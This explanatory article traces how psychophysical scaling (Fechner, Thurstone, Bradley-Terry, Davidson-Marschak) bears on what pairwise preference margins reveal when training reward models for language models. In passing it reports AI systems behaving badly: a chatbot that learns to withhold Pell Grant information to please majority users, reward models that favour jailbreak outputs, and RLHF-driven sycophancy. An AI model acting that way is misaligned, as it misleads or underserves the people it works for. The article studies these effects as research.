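# How much information pairwise preference margins carry: what psychophysical scaling shows

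## What is a preference margin, and where do margins appear in AI training?

A preference margin is how much better one thing is than another to the person comparing them. Margins matter in AI because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and sometimes they also state how much better it is. A training procedure turns these judgments into numbers and uses them to adjust the model. Since the nineteenth century, researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures sensations, have studied what such comparisons reveal about the size of a difference.

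*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred it. Few people would disagree with that choice. For a closer comparison, suppose both answers name Ramaphosa, but only answer A suggests checking a recent source. If 60 of 100 judges prefer A and 40 prefer B, how much better is A?

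People use the word "margin" for four different quantities here. The question is about the score difference, which is the preference margin in the strict sense. If each judge places some value on each answer, a score that nobody can observe, the score difference is the true gap between A's score and B's. The 100 judgments give the choice rate, the share of judgments in which A wins, which is 60 per cent. A pollster would also call A's 20-point lead a margin, but that lead is a count of votes and doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels.

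A judge can also give a grade, which states the strength of a preference directly, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in some early work, that has no tie, so the judge must favor one answer. The reward gap comes from a separate model, the reward model, which developers train to predict what judges will prefer. This model gives each answer a number, the reward, and the reward gap is the difference between the rewards for A and B.

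Knowing one of these quantities does not determine the others. A choice rate of 60 per cent could come from 100 people who all find the answers nearly equal and waver between them, or from 60 who mildly like the advice and 40 who find it very irritating. The two groups would give quite different grades. The reward gap could also differ, because the reward model computes it from the text of the answers after training on thousands of other pairs.

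### How comparisons train a language model

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps in Lambert's account. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, largely by having it imitate good answers. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model rates each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make highly rated answers more probable. This last step can involve thousands or millions of batches of answers, too many for human judges to rate, so developers use the reward model instead.

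Comparisons suit the second step because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that produces a single number, the reward. This number is meaningless until the model is trained on comparisons. For each comparison, the model computes a reward for the winner and a reward for the loser, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the winner's reward relative to the loser's.

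How far it should rise depends on an assumption about how score differences produce choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If A has strength 1.5 and B has strength 1, A wins 1.5 times out of 2.5, or 60 per cent of the time. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score *s* turns the rule into

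P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives a choice rate of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Anyone who trusts the curve can also run it backwards. For the pair above,

s_A − s_B = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

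Only the difference between two scores has meaning. Scores of 0.405 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 7.405 and 7, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise choices determine rewards only relative to one another, so a reward of 7 on its own carries no information about quality.

Training uses the same formula in the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's rewards fit a judgment and that the algorithm tries to make small:

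loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser).

When a model is trained with this loss on all 100 judgments of the example pair, each vote for A pushes the reward gap up with a force of 1 − σ(gap), and each vote for B pushes it down with a force of σ(gap). At a gap of zero, every vote has a force of 0.5, so the votes for A total 30, the votes for B total 20, and the gap grows. At a gap of 0.405, the 60 votes for A have a force of 0.4 each and the 40 votes for B have 0.6 each, so both sides total 24 and the gap stops changing. The average loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a model that treats the answers as equal and 0.927 for one that overstates the gap at 2. Training on all 100 votes therefore leads to the score difference that the Bradley-Terry formula implies, which is the true difference only if the formula describes the judges correctly.

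### Weber, Fechner and the just noticeable difference

The calculation above depends on disagreement among the judges. If all 100 had preferred A, the formula would have returned an infinite difference. The idea of using inconsistent judgments to measure a difference is much older than machine learning and comes from experiments in which people lifted weights.

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber asked how much heavier one weight must be than another before a person notices. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *7.2 Psychophysics*, a typical subject could just tell 15 grams from 15.5 and 90 grams from 93, a difference of about one thirtieth in both cases. Psychologists call the smallest detectable difference the just noticeable difference, and Weber's law states that it is a constant fraction of the starting weight.

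Gustav Theodor Fechner, a physicist at Leipzig, had a more ambitious question: how does the strength of a sensation depend on the strength of the stimulus that causes it? Nobody can put a sensation on a balance. Wozniak (1999), in *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik*, dates Fechner's way round this to 22 October 1850, when it occurred to him to measure an increase in sensation by the relative increase in physical energy needed to produce it. Ten years later Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, set out the mathematics. A small increase in sensation, dγ, is proportional to the relative increase in the stimulus, dβ/β. Adding up the small increases from the threshold b, where sensation begins, gives

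γ = k log(β / b).

Sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, so going from 10 to 11 units adds as much sensation as going from 100 to 110.

Wozniak describes the just noticeable difference as Fechner's unit, with all such differences treated as equal. Dzhafarov and Colonius object that neither of the two derivations in the *Elements* uses just noticeable differences, and that Fechner regarded counting them as an approximation that is good when Weber's fraction is small. The derivation above fits their reading, since it counts no noticeable steps. There is less doubt about what Fechner meant by the size of a difference. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he held that measuring a perceived difference means finding how many times it contains a smaller one. He also held that two sensations can differ without the person perceiving any difference, an early form of the distinction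 between the score difference and the grade.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person holding 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other. Over many trials, the 18-gram weight will sometimes feel heavier. Fechner explained this by proposing that the feeling of heaviness fluctuates around an average from trial to trial. The closer the two averages are, the more often the lighter weight feels heavier. The error rate therefore measures how far apart the two feelings are relative to their fluctuation. If the person never made a mistake, the experimenter would learn only which weight was heavier. In Fechner's "method of right and wrong cases", the experimenter counts the right answers over many trials and uses the normal curve to convert their share into a measure of sensitivity.

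Whether the fluctuation counts as error is debatable. The encyclopedia treats it as noise in the nervous system. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gustav Theodor Fechner*, Michael Heidelberger writes that Fechner saw it as the individual's free way of reacting, with no true value to deviate from. The dispute hardly matters for weights, because a balance can show which one is heavier. It matters more for the 40 judges who preferred answer B, because no instrument could show that they are wrong.

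If the just noticeable difference marks a real threshold, people comparing stimuli that differ by less than this should be right only half the time. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested this in 1885 in *On Small Differences in Sensation*. They applied slightly different pressures to a fingertip, asked which was greater, and had the subject mark his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that answering at all seemed nonsensical. In one series Peirce marked 706 answers zero and was right in 62 per cent of them, and Jastrow was right in 70 per cent of his 1,123 zero-confidence answers. They concluded that no threshold exists and that a smaller difference only brings the share of right answers closer to one half.

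Their confidence marks were an early kind of grade. On average, the marks rose in proportion to the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right, the same expression that gives 0.405 for the 60 per cent pair. But the scale changed when Jastrow moved on to smaller differences in weight. His accuracy improved while his confidence fell sharply, apparently because he no longer had the larger differences in mind for comparison.

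In 1892, after more than 20,000 judgments, James McKeen Cattell and George Fullerton were more critical of the just noticeable difference. In *The Psychophysics of Movement*, they had an observer make arm movements just noticeably longer than 500 millimetres. The average excess was 60.1 millimetres in one group of 100 attempts and 21.5 in another, although the scatter of the movements barely changed. Observers who believed they could perceive the smallest differences tended to be the worst at perceiving them. Cattell and Fullerton recommended instead using the difference that an observer judges correctly 75 per cent of the time, which they thought took at least 100 judgments to find. For weights of about 100 grams, this difference averaged 6.2 grams, while observers would have needed a difference of about 21 grams to be right 99 times out of 100.

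On this definition, the just noticeable difference is a statistical convention that can also be applied to AI answers. A choice rate of 75 per cent corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, so the example pair, at 0.405, is a little over a third of a just noticeable difference apart. The method does not need a physical scale such as grams. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose law of comparative judgment made the method general, argued in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927) that it applies to anything we can describe as "more" or "less", such as the excellence of handwriting.

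### Direction in the data, size in the reward

A psychophysicist would show the example pair to many judges, or to one judge many times. Developers of language models rarely do this, and most training pairs get one judgment or a few. Lambert puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. When judges do supply grades, developers commonly reduce them to a binary label for which response won. Some developers have used the grades in the loss as a margin term, a number subtracted from the reward gap, but this has not become standard practice.

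Suppose a single judge sees the example pair and picks A. The dataset gains one entry with A as the winner, though four times in ten the winner would be B. The loss on this pair is 0.511 at a reward gap of 0.405, 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling however large the gap becomes, so nothing in this entry pulls the gap back down. The other pairs do the most to limit the gap, along with the limits of the network and the common practice of going through the data only once. If thousands of other pairs also compare an answer with advice to one without, and the advice wins 60 per cent of the time, the reward model can combine those single votes and arrive at a moderate gap. Whether it does so depends on how alike the pairs are.

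The last step of training then uses the size of the gap. In the objective that Liu and colleagues describe, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the language model's earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of writing A rather than B equal the earlier odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ). If τ is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to write either answer, a reward gap of 0.405 makes A about 58 times as likely as B, and a gap of 0.81 makes it more than 3,000 times as likely. A test that only checks whether a reward model picks the same winner as the judge would score two reward models with these gaps equally.

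## How does psychophysics turn inconsistent choices into distances?

The Bradley-Terry formula turned a choice rate of 60 per cent into a score difference of 0.405. Louis Thurstone's method, published a quarter of a century earlier in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), shows more clearly where such a number comes from. Thurstone treated each choice as a comparison between two fluctuating impressions and used the size of the fluctuations as his unit of distance.

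### From fluctuating impressions to a score difference

Suppose one judge compares answers A and B many times. Her impression of A fluctuates, as Fechner had proposed for weights. Thurstone called the process behind this impression the "discriminal process", a deliberately vague name, because he did not want his argument to depend on whether the process is mental or physiological. A's score is the value her impressions centre on, and A's discriminal dispersion is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter around the score. An item that is hard to judge has a large dispersion. *Psychophysical Analysis* gives the example of a handwriting specimen in German script, which might stir up prejudices unrelated to the handwriting.

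On each occasion A and B both produce an impression, and the judge prefers the item with the higher one. Thurstone assumed that she follows the difference however tiny it is and never declares a tie. If the impressions of each item follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then so does the difference between them. Its average is the score difference, S_A − S_B, and its standard deviation is

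σ_AB = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B),

where σ_A and σ_B are the two dispersions and r is the correlation between the impressions. The correlation is positive if A tends to look unusually good on the same occasions as B.

A wins whenever the difference is above zero. How often that happens depends on how many standard deviations separate the average from zero:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / σ_AB),

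where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. A table or a computer can run Φ backwards. If z is the value at which Φ(z) equals the observed choice rate, then

S_A − S_B = z √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B).

Under the law of comparative judgment, if people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, z is 0.253, so A's score exceeds B's by about a quarter of the standard deviation of the difference. The choices between A and B give only this ratio of difference to noise, so a large difference with a lot of noise can produce the same 60 per cent as a small difference with little noise.

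### Five cases

To solve his law for the scores, Thurstone needed at least as many equations as unknowns. Comparing every pair among n items gives n(n − 1)/2 choice rates, and each supplies one equation. Every item has an unknown score and an unknown dispersion, but one item can serve as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. If each pair also has its own correlation, the correlations alone are as numerous as the equations, so no amount of data can determine the scores. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, each adding an assumption to those of the case before.

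| Case | Assumption | Unknowns for n items | Fewest items |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, many repetitions, the same correlation for every pair | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| II | The law also holds for many judges who see each pair once | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| III | The correlation is zero | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| IV | The dispersions are similar | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| V | The dispersions are equal | n − 1 | 2 |

Case III assumes zero correlation between a judge's errors on the two specimens, although two effects push it in opposite directions. A judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, because a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complex items such as handwriting or children's drawings and thought zero a safe value there. Case IV replaces the square root with a sum, S_A − S_B = 0.707z(σ_A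 + σ_B), which made calculation by hand much easier. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, the shortcut is only 2 per cent off.

In Case V the common dispersion becomes the unit, the square root becomes √2, and the law shrinks to

S_A − S_B = 1.414z.

The example pair is then 0.358 units apart. Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse scaling, warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test, and expected Case IV to prove the most useful. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, report that Case V became the popular version anyway. They prefer to set each item's variance, the square of its dispersion, to one half, which removes the factor of 1.414 and puts the example pair 0.253 units apart. The same 60 votes therefore give a distance of 0.358, 0.253 or, under Bradley-Terry, 0.405, each correct in its own unit.

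With more than two answers, the equations usually disagree a little. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of judgments, B beats C in 70 per cent and A beats C in 75 per cent. The z-values are 0.253, 0.524 and 0.674, but the first two add up to 0.778. In the least-squares solution that Tsukida and Gupta describe, an item's score is its average z-value against all the items, counting the comparison with itself as zero. This puts A at 0.309, B at 0.090 and C at −0.400, and these scores predict choice rates of 59, 69 and 76 per cent. Much larger gaps between predicted and observed rates would be a reason to doubt the model.

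A model can have enough equations and still have more than one solution. Two items with dispersions of 1 and no correlation have a difference with variance 2. So do two items with dispersions of 1.414 and a correlation of one half, and comparisons cannot distinguish the two pairs. Tsai's *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (2000) describes the families of dispersions and correlations that are equivalent to Case III and Case V in this way. The same problem arises in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which uses Thurstone's model. The data determine how much the difference between two chatbots varies, but many combinations of individual variances and correlations fit equally well. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, reports that a model of n items needs n + 2 constraints to have one solution if the dispersions and correlations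 are all free.

### Why the normal curve?

The derivation used a normal distribution because Thurstone defined the psychological scale so that a judge's impressions of an item, such as a handwriting sample, are normal on it. He considered the scale "at best an artificial construct", with no markings until somebody adds them, so he spaced the items to make the impressions normal rather than assuming that they were.

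A definition of this kind can still fail, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one item normally distributed may not do the same for its neighbours. *Psychophysical Analysis* reports that a simpler rule, with distances inversely proportional to frequencies, failed because the distance between the same two points changed with the item used to measure it. Under the normal rule, the distances stayed nearly constant in several studies, although the normal curve did not fit every stimulus. Thurstone believed that only one shape of distribution could give consistent distances, but he admitted that he had no proof that it was the normal one. He thought such a proof would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

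The Bradley-Terry model is a similar alternative. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the model's noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel values follows the logistic curve. The table below converts choice rates into score differences with each link function, using the standard deviation of the difference as the unit in both columns.

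| Choice rate | Normal | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.81 |

The logistic curve gives smaller distances than the normal curve until the choice rate reaches about 96 per cent, and larger ones beyond that. Tsukida and Gupta conclude that the two models produce very similar results in practice. This is true for most pairs of AI answers, so it would be hard to tell the models apart with Thurstone's consistency test. The curves differ more for one-sided pairs. The distance for a 99 per cent preference is about 9 times that for a 60 per cent preference on the normal scale and about 11 times on the logistic one.

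The noise provides the unit of distance, whichever curve one picks. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed using the dispersion of one standard item as the unit and called it the "standard discriminal error". He preferred it to the just noticeable difference, which he regarded as a physical quantity, measured in units such as grams. His unit needs no physical scale, but it makes every distance depend on how consistent the judges are. If the judges of the example pair became half as noisy while both scores stayed the same, the choice rate would rise from 60 to 69 per cent and the Case V distance would double, from 0.36 to 0.72. A developer could see the same effect after giving judges clearer instructions, even if neither answer changed.

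### When some items are harder to judge

Noise that varies from item to item does more damage, because it distorts the distances relative to one another. Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagined several hundred people judging three handwriting specimens. They agree closely about A, less about B and least about C, so that the dispersions are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B's score is 1 unit above A's, and C's is 1.5 units above B's. With no correlation, the law gives

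P(B preferred to A) = Φ(1 / √(1² + 1.5²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71 per cent,

P(C preferred to B) = Φ(1.5 / √(1.5² + 2.25²)) = Φ(0.555) = 71 per cent.

The choice rates are identical although one distance is one and a half times the other, so Case V would assign 0.78 units to both. Only the comparison of A with C shows the error, and the discrepancy is small. The true choice rate for that pair is 84.5 per cent, while Case V predicts 86.6 per cent by adding its two equal steps.

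In Thurstone's other example, which is the opposite case, specimens B and C have the same score, well above A's, but C is much harder to judge. People prefer B to A perhaps 90 or 95 per cent of the time and C to A only 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Dispersions of 1 for A and B and 3 for C, with a distance of 2.1, give 93 and 75 per cent. When people compare B and C directly, they choose each half the time, although reading the earlier rates as distances would place B far above C.

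Case V therefore rests on the rule that differences people notice equally often are equal. Thurstone called this rule the Fullerton-Cattell theorem in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* and accepted it for many simple kinds of stimuli. In studies of lifted weights, for example, experimenters can use cylinders that look alike and keep them at the same temperature. Thurstone doubted that English compositions were uniform enough for the rule to hold, and chatbot answers resemble compositions more than cylinders. Judges would probably agree more closely about an arithmetic answer than about a poem.

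### One wavering judge or a divided crowd

So far, all the noise could come from one person who changes her mind. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each judge sees each pair once, so the spread across judges replaces the spread within one judge. This case matters for AI because few datasets contain a hundred judgments of the same pair by one person. Thurstone was comfortable with the substitution for judgments of weight but less certain about it for judgments of handwriting. For a group, normality becomes an assumption, which he considered safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

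Such a split can reverse the result. Suppose the 60 judges who mildly like the advice in answer A think it better by 1 unit, and the 40 who find the advice irritating think it worse by 5. A still wins 60 per cent of the votes, and Case V still places it 0.36 units above B, but the average judge places it 1.4 units below. (This average relies on the strong assumption that one judge's unit equals another's.) The formula fails here because the judges' values form two separate clumps, and the votes show which clump is larger but not how far each lies from zero.

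*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem for reward models. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but does great harm to the students who depend on the grant.

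They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward that can take any value for each answer. For any one person in any one context, the count depends only on which answer is better, not on how much better it is. Asking people for numerical values and fitting those by least squares would recover the average value instead. Thurstone's noisy judge fits this framework as a person whose hidden context is a fresh random error for each item. If those errors are independent and equally large, the answer with the higher score also has the higher Borda count, so the ranking is correct. The ranking can be wrong when the "errors" are lasting differences between people.

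Votes from a crowd don't show which situation holds. Treating disagreement as noise is a modelling choice, and recent papers differ on it. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one unstated assumption of the usual procedure is that pooling judges who disagree recovers the true signal. The paper notes that work on diverse values disputes this, and adds that some responses may reflect no underlying preference at all. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates errors from disagreement before training. It discards logically inconsistent labels, and keeps the variation when two annotators agree on the winner but one calls the loser "normal" and the other "bad".

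The noise can also come from the judge. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), a number that depends on the judge's characteristics sets how strongly the true reward affects the choice. At the standard value of 1, a judge prefers answer A in the example pair 60 per cent of the time. At 2 the rate is 69 per cent, at 0 the judge is guessing, and below 0 the judge tends to pick the worse answer. Because the model assumes one true reward for everyone, a judge with unusual taste appears to have poor judgment.

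### Reward models that learn the noise

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model uses the same noise level for every answer, so it can only account for disagreement among judges by shrinking the reward gap. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found smaller gaps when they trained the model on each answer's share of the votes than when they trained it on the majority's choice alone. A small gap may therefore mean that judges all see the answers as nearly equal, or that one answer is much better on average but hard to judge.

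Thurstone's law suggests a remedy, which is to let the model estimate the dispersion as well. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer two numbers, a mean r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

This is Case III with a neural network supplying the scores and dispersions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested an early model of this family on combined data from judges instructed to choose the more helpful answer and judges instructed to choose the one that did not comply with harmful requests. The data did not identify which instruction each judge had followed, but the model predicted a wide spread of values where the two aims conflict. Penalising answers with a wide spread also made the model much less likely to favour the outputs of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

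*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) keeps the logistic curve and adds normal noise to each reward. During training, the variance tends to fall for pairs the model predicts correctly and rise for pairs it gets wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that the added noise smooths the logistic curve, so the same reward gap gives a choice rate closer to one half. The paper nevertheless follows the more common practice of leaving all the randomness in the label and none in the reward. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart when the data show only the winner and loser of each pair.

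Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise choices cannot determine the means and standard deviations that a Gaussian reward model outputs. Adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, as with Bradley-Terry scores, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. In Thurstone's example, dispersions of 2, 3 and 4.5 with distances of 2 and 3 would again give 71 per cent for both comparisons. Thurstone resolved both ambiguities by convention, using one specimen to set the zero point and the unit.

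Fixing one zero point and one unit is not enough for AI answers. People compare answers to the same question, so each question can have its own zero point and unit. Doubling all the means and standard deviations for questions about cooking, while leaving those about law alone, would not change any predicted choice. The questions are linked only by the network's tendency to treat similar texts similarly. A question with just two answers also supplies only one equation, whereas Case III needs four items and all six comparisons between them. The same limit appears in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tests whether strong judgments from some annotators predict agreement by another whose vote the researchers held back. The test cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from a gap that is larger relative to the noise, because nobody observes the true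 gap or scale for each question.

The solution that Fang and colleagues propose is to judge answers singly as well as in pairs. They fix two thresholds, τ₁ and a higher τ₂, which one can think of as the borders between bad, normal and good. Each answer receives two labels, or anchors, which state whether its value reaches each threshold. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching them, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

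z₁ = (r − τ₁) / s and z₂ = (r − τ₂) / s.

These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), r = τ₁ + s z₁.

If the thresholds are 0 and 2, an answer that reaches the lower one 84 per cent of the time and the upper one 50 per cent of the time has z-values of about 1 and 0, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2. An answer that reaches them 98 and 50 per cent of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. Because each answer is solved separately, the method also removes the ambiguity between questions. The unit is now the distance between the thresholds instead of the noise. This requires "good" to mean the same thing for a poem as for an arithmetic problem. The method also still assumes a normal curve, which it can't test because it needs both equations to solve for the two unknowns.

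In simulations with known means and standard deviations, the anchored model recovered both, and models trained on comparisons alone did not. It still outperformed the plain Gaussian model when the researchers corrupted up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels. They then trained reward models on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset with several judgments per pair, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model was right 79.4 per cent of the time and the Gaussian model without anchors 78.7 per cent, so the extra output alone did not improve accuracy. Three anchored versions scored between 79.9 and 83.8 per cent. But on PPE-P, another benchmark, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 59.3 per cent and one of the anchored models 58.2.

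The estimated noise also helped in choosing answers. When the researchers picked the best of several answers by a pessimistic estimate (the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation), a separate, larger reward model rated the chosen answers more highly.

These gains are weaker evidence about human noise than the proof might suggest. The theorem requires the anchor labels to come from the same fluctuating value that drives the comparisons. In the experiments with real data, the researchers made the labels by having an existing reward model or a language model judge score each answer, then cutting the scores at two points. Part of the improvement may come from information in those outside models, which the Bradley-Terry and plain Gaussian models did not have. The standard deviations may likewise reflect how well the network can predict another model's scores. Measuring the dispersion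 that Thurstone had in mind would require labels from the people who made the comparisons.

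## Can the size of a preference be recovered from choices alone?

Suppose developers could ask unlimited judges and so knew the exact choice rate for every pair of answers. In statistics, such data identify a quantity if only one value of it fits them. The choice rates identify the direction of a preference, because a rate above one half means that the first answer has the higher score. For a single pair, they identify the size of the preference only when combined with a link function, the curve that converts score differences into choice rates.

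Reward models usually use the logistic curve, but there are many others. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) allows any curve that rises with the score difference and treats the two answers symmetrically. The table compares the logistic and normal curves with the Cauchy curve, which describes noise with frequent extreme values. People prefer the better answer 60 per cent of the time in one pair and 90 per cent in another.

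| Link function | Difference at 60% | Difference at 90% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.405 | 2.197 | 5.4 |
| Normal | 0.253 | 1.282 | 5.1 |
| Cauchy | 0.325 | 3.078 | 9.5 |

Each curve has its own unit, so only the ratios can be compared. The 90 per cent difference is larger than the other on all three curves, as it would be on any rising curve, but it is about five times as large on two of them and more than nine times as large on the third. A reward model trained on these two pairs with the usual loss would give a ratio of 5.4 even if the judges' noise were Cauchy, and no one could detect the mistake from the two choice rates alone.

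### Testing the curve with three answers

Connected comparisons can reveal the size of a preference, because score differences must add up. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, the logistic curve puts each difference at 1.10 and the difference between A and C at 2.20, so A should beat C 90.0 per cent of the time. The normal curve predicts 91.1 per cent and the Cauchy curve 85.2 per cent.

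If developers knew the two 75 per cent rates exactly, about 350 judgments of A against C would usually be enough to tell logistic noise from Cauchy noise. The logistic and normal predictions are only 1.1 percentage points apart, so developers would need about 5,300 judgments of that pair to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

Even then, the test assumes that all three answers are equally noisy. If B's dispersion is about 10 per cent smaller than that of A and C, the normal curve's prediction drops from 91.1 to 90.0 per cent. A result of 90.0 per cent would therefore fit either logistic noise that is the same for every answer or normal noise that is slightly smaller for B.

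Some choice rates fit no curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, here called W, X, Y and Z. X beats Z 98 per cent of the time, Z beats Y 94 per cent of the time and Y beats X 64 per cent of the time, a circle that no set of scores can produce. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such circles arise when different qualities of the answers dominate different comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model still assigns rewards to the four answers in the example, but their average is lower for W and X than for Y and Z, even though the average log-odds of the choices between the two groups favour W and X.

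### Letting the choices set the scale

The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak tried to do without an assumed curve. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), they required only that larger choice rates go with larger score differences. If P(A, B) is the rate at which people prefer A to B, and u is the score, then

P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

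Adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides of the second inequality gives u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D). The choice rates must therefore satisfy what Davidson and Marschak called the quadruple condition: if P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D), then P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D). An experimenter can check this condition without knowing any scores.

They proved that suitable scores exist if the quadruple condition holds and the supply of alternatives is rich enough. For example, any two alternatives must have a third halfway between them, which loses to the better one as often as it beats the worse one. Gerard Debreu obtained a similar result in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). His conditions, as Davidson and Marschak summarise them, include the quadruple condition, an alternative for every intermediate choice rate, and a continuous relationship between P(A, C) and the rates P(A, B) and P(B, C). In both theories, the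 choices determine every score once someone picks a zero point and a unit.

The rich supply matters because it would let one measure the shape of the curve instead of assuming it. In a long row of answers where each one beats the next 55 per cent of the time, the steps would be equal by definition, so one could measure any difference by counting the steps that fit into it. The 60 per cent difference would contain about 2 steps under all three curves. The 90 per cent difference would contain about 11 steps if the noise were logistic, 10 if normal and 19 if Cauchy.

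A prompt with three answers offers nothing like this. For three alternatives, the axioms require only "strong stochastic transitivity": if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the answers meet this condition and A beats B more often than B beats C, we can infer that B's score is closer to C's than to A's, but not how close.

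Thurstone's example of a handwriting specimen that is hard to judge violates the quadruple condition. B and C tie, and B beats A 93 per cent of the time, so C should beat A at least that often, but it does so only 75 per cent of the time. His other example, with rates of 71, 71 and 84.5 per cent, satisfies the condition even though one distance is one and a half times the other. A small set of answers can therefore pass the test and still yield the wrong distances. More answers allow stricter tests, but Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*, points out that the quadruple condition alone is necessary but not sufficient for a scale with meaningful differences.

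The theory also leaves out unanimous choices. Everyone prefers six cents to five cents, and everyone prefers thousands of dollars to nothing. Both choice rates are 100 per cent, so the definition would make the two differences equal, which Davidson and Marschak considered absurd. They suggested excluding such pairs from the definition but didn't work out how the axioms would have to change. The same problem arises in comparisons of AI answers whenever one answer is plainly wrong.

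### What the differences measure

Even if judges' choices satisfy all of these axioms, the recovered differences may not measure anything the judges care about, such as how much they benefit from the better answer.

One reason we cannot recover the size of a preference from choices alone is that defining it as a difference between scores assumes that subtraction is the right comparison. Take three answers with Bradley-Terry strengths of 1, 2 and 4, so that each beats the one below it 67 per cent of the time. Their scores are the logarithms of these strengths, so the two steps between them are equal, at 0.69 each. Measured in strengths, the steps are 1 and 2. Both scales predict the same choices, one from differences and the other from ratios, so we cannot determine from the choices whether the second step is as large as the first or twice as large. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based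 cardinal utility*, would call the scores "relatively cardinal", meaning that their differences have a definite size only within a given format.

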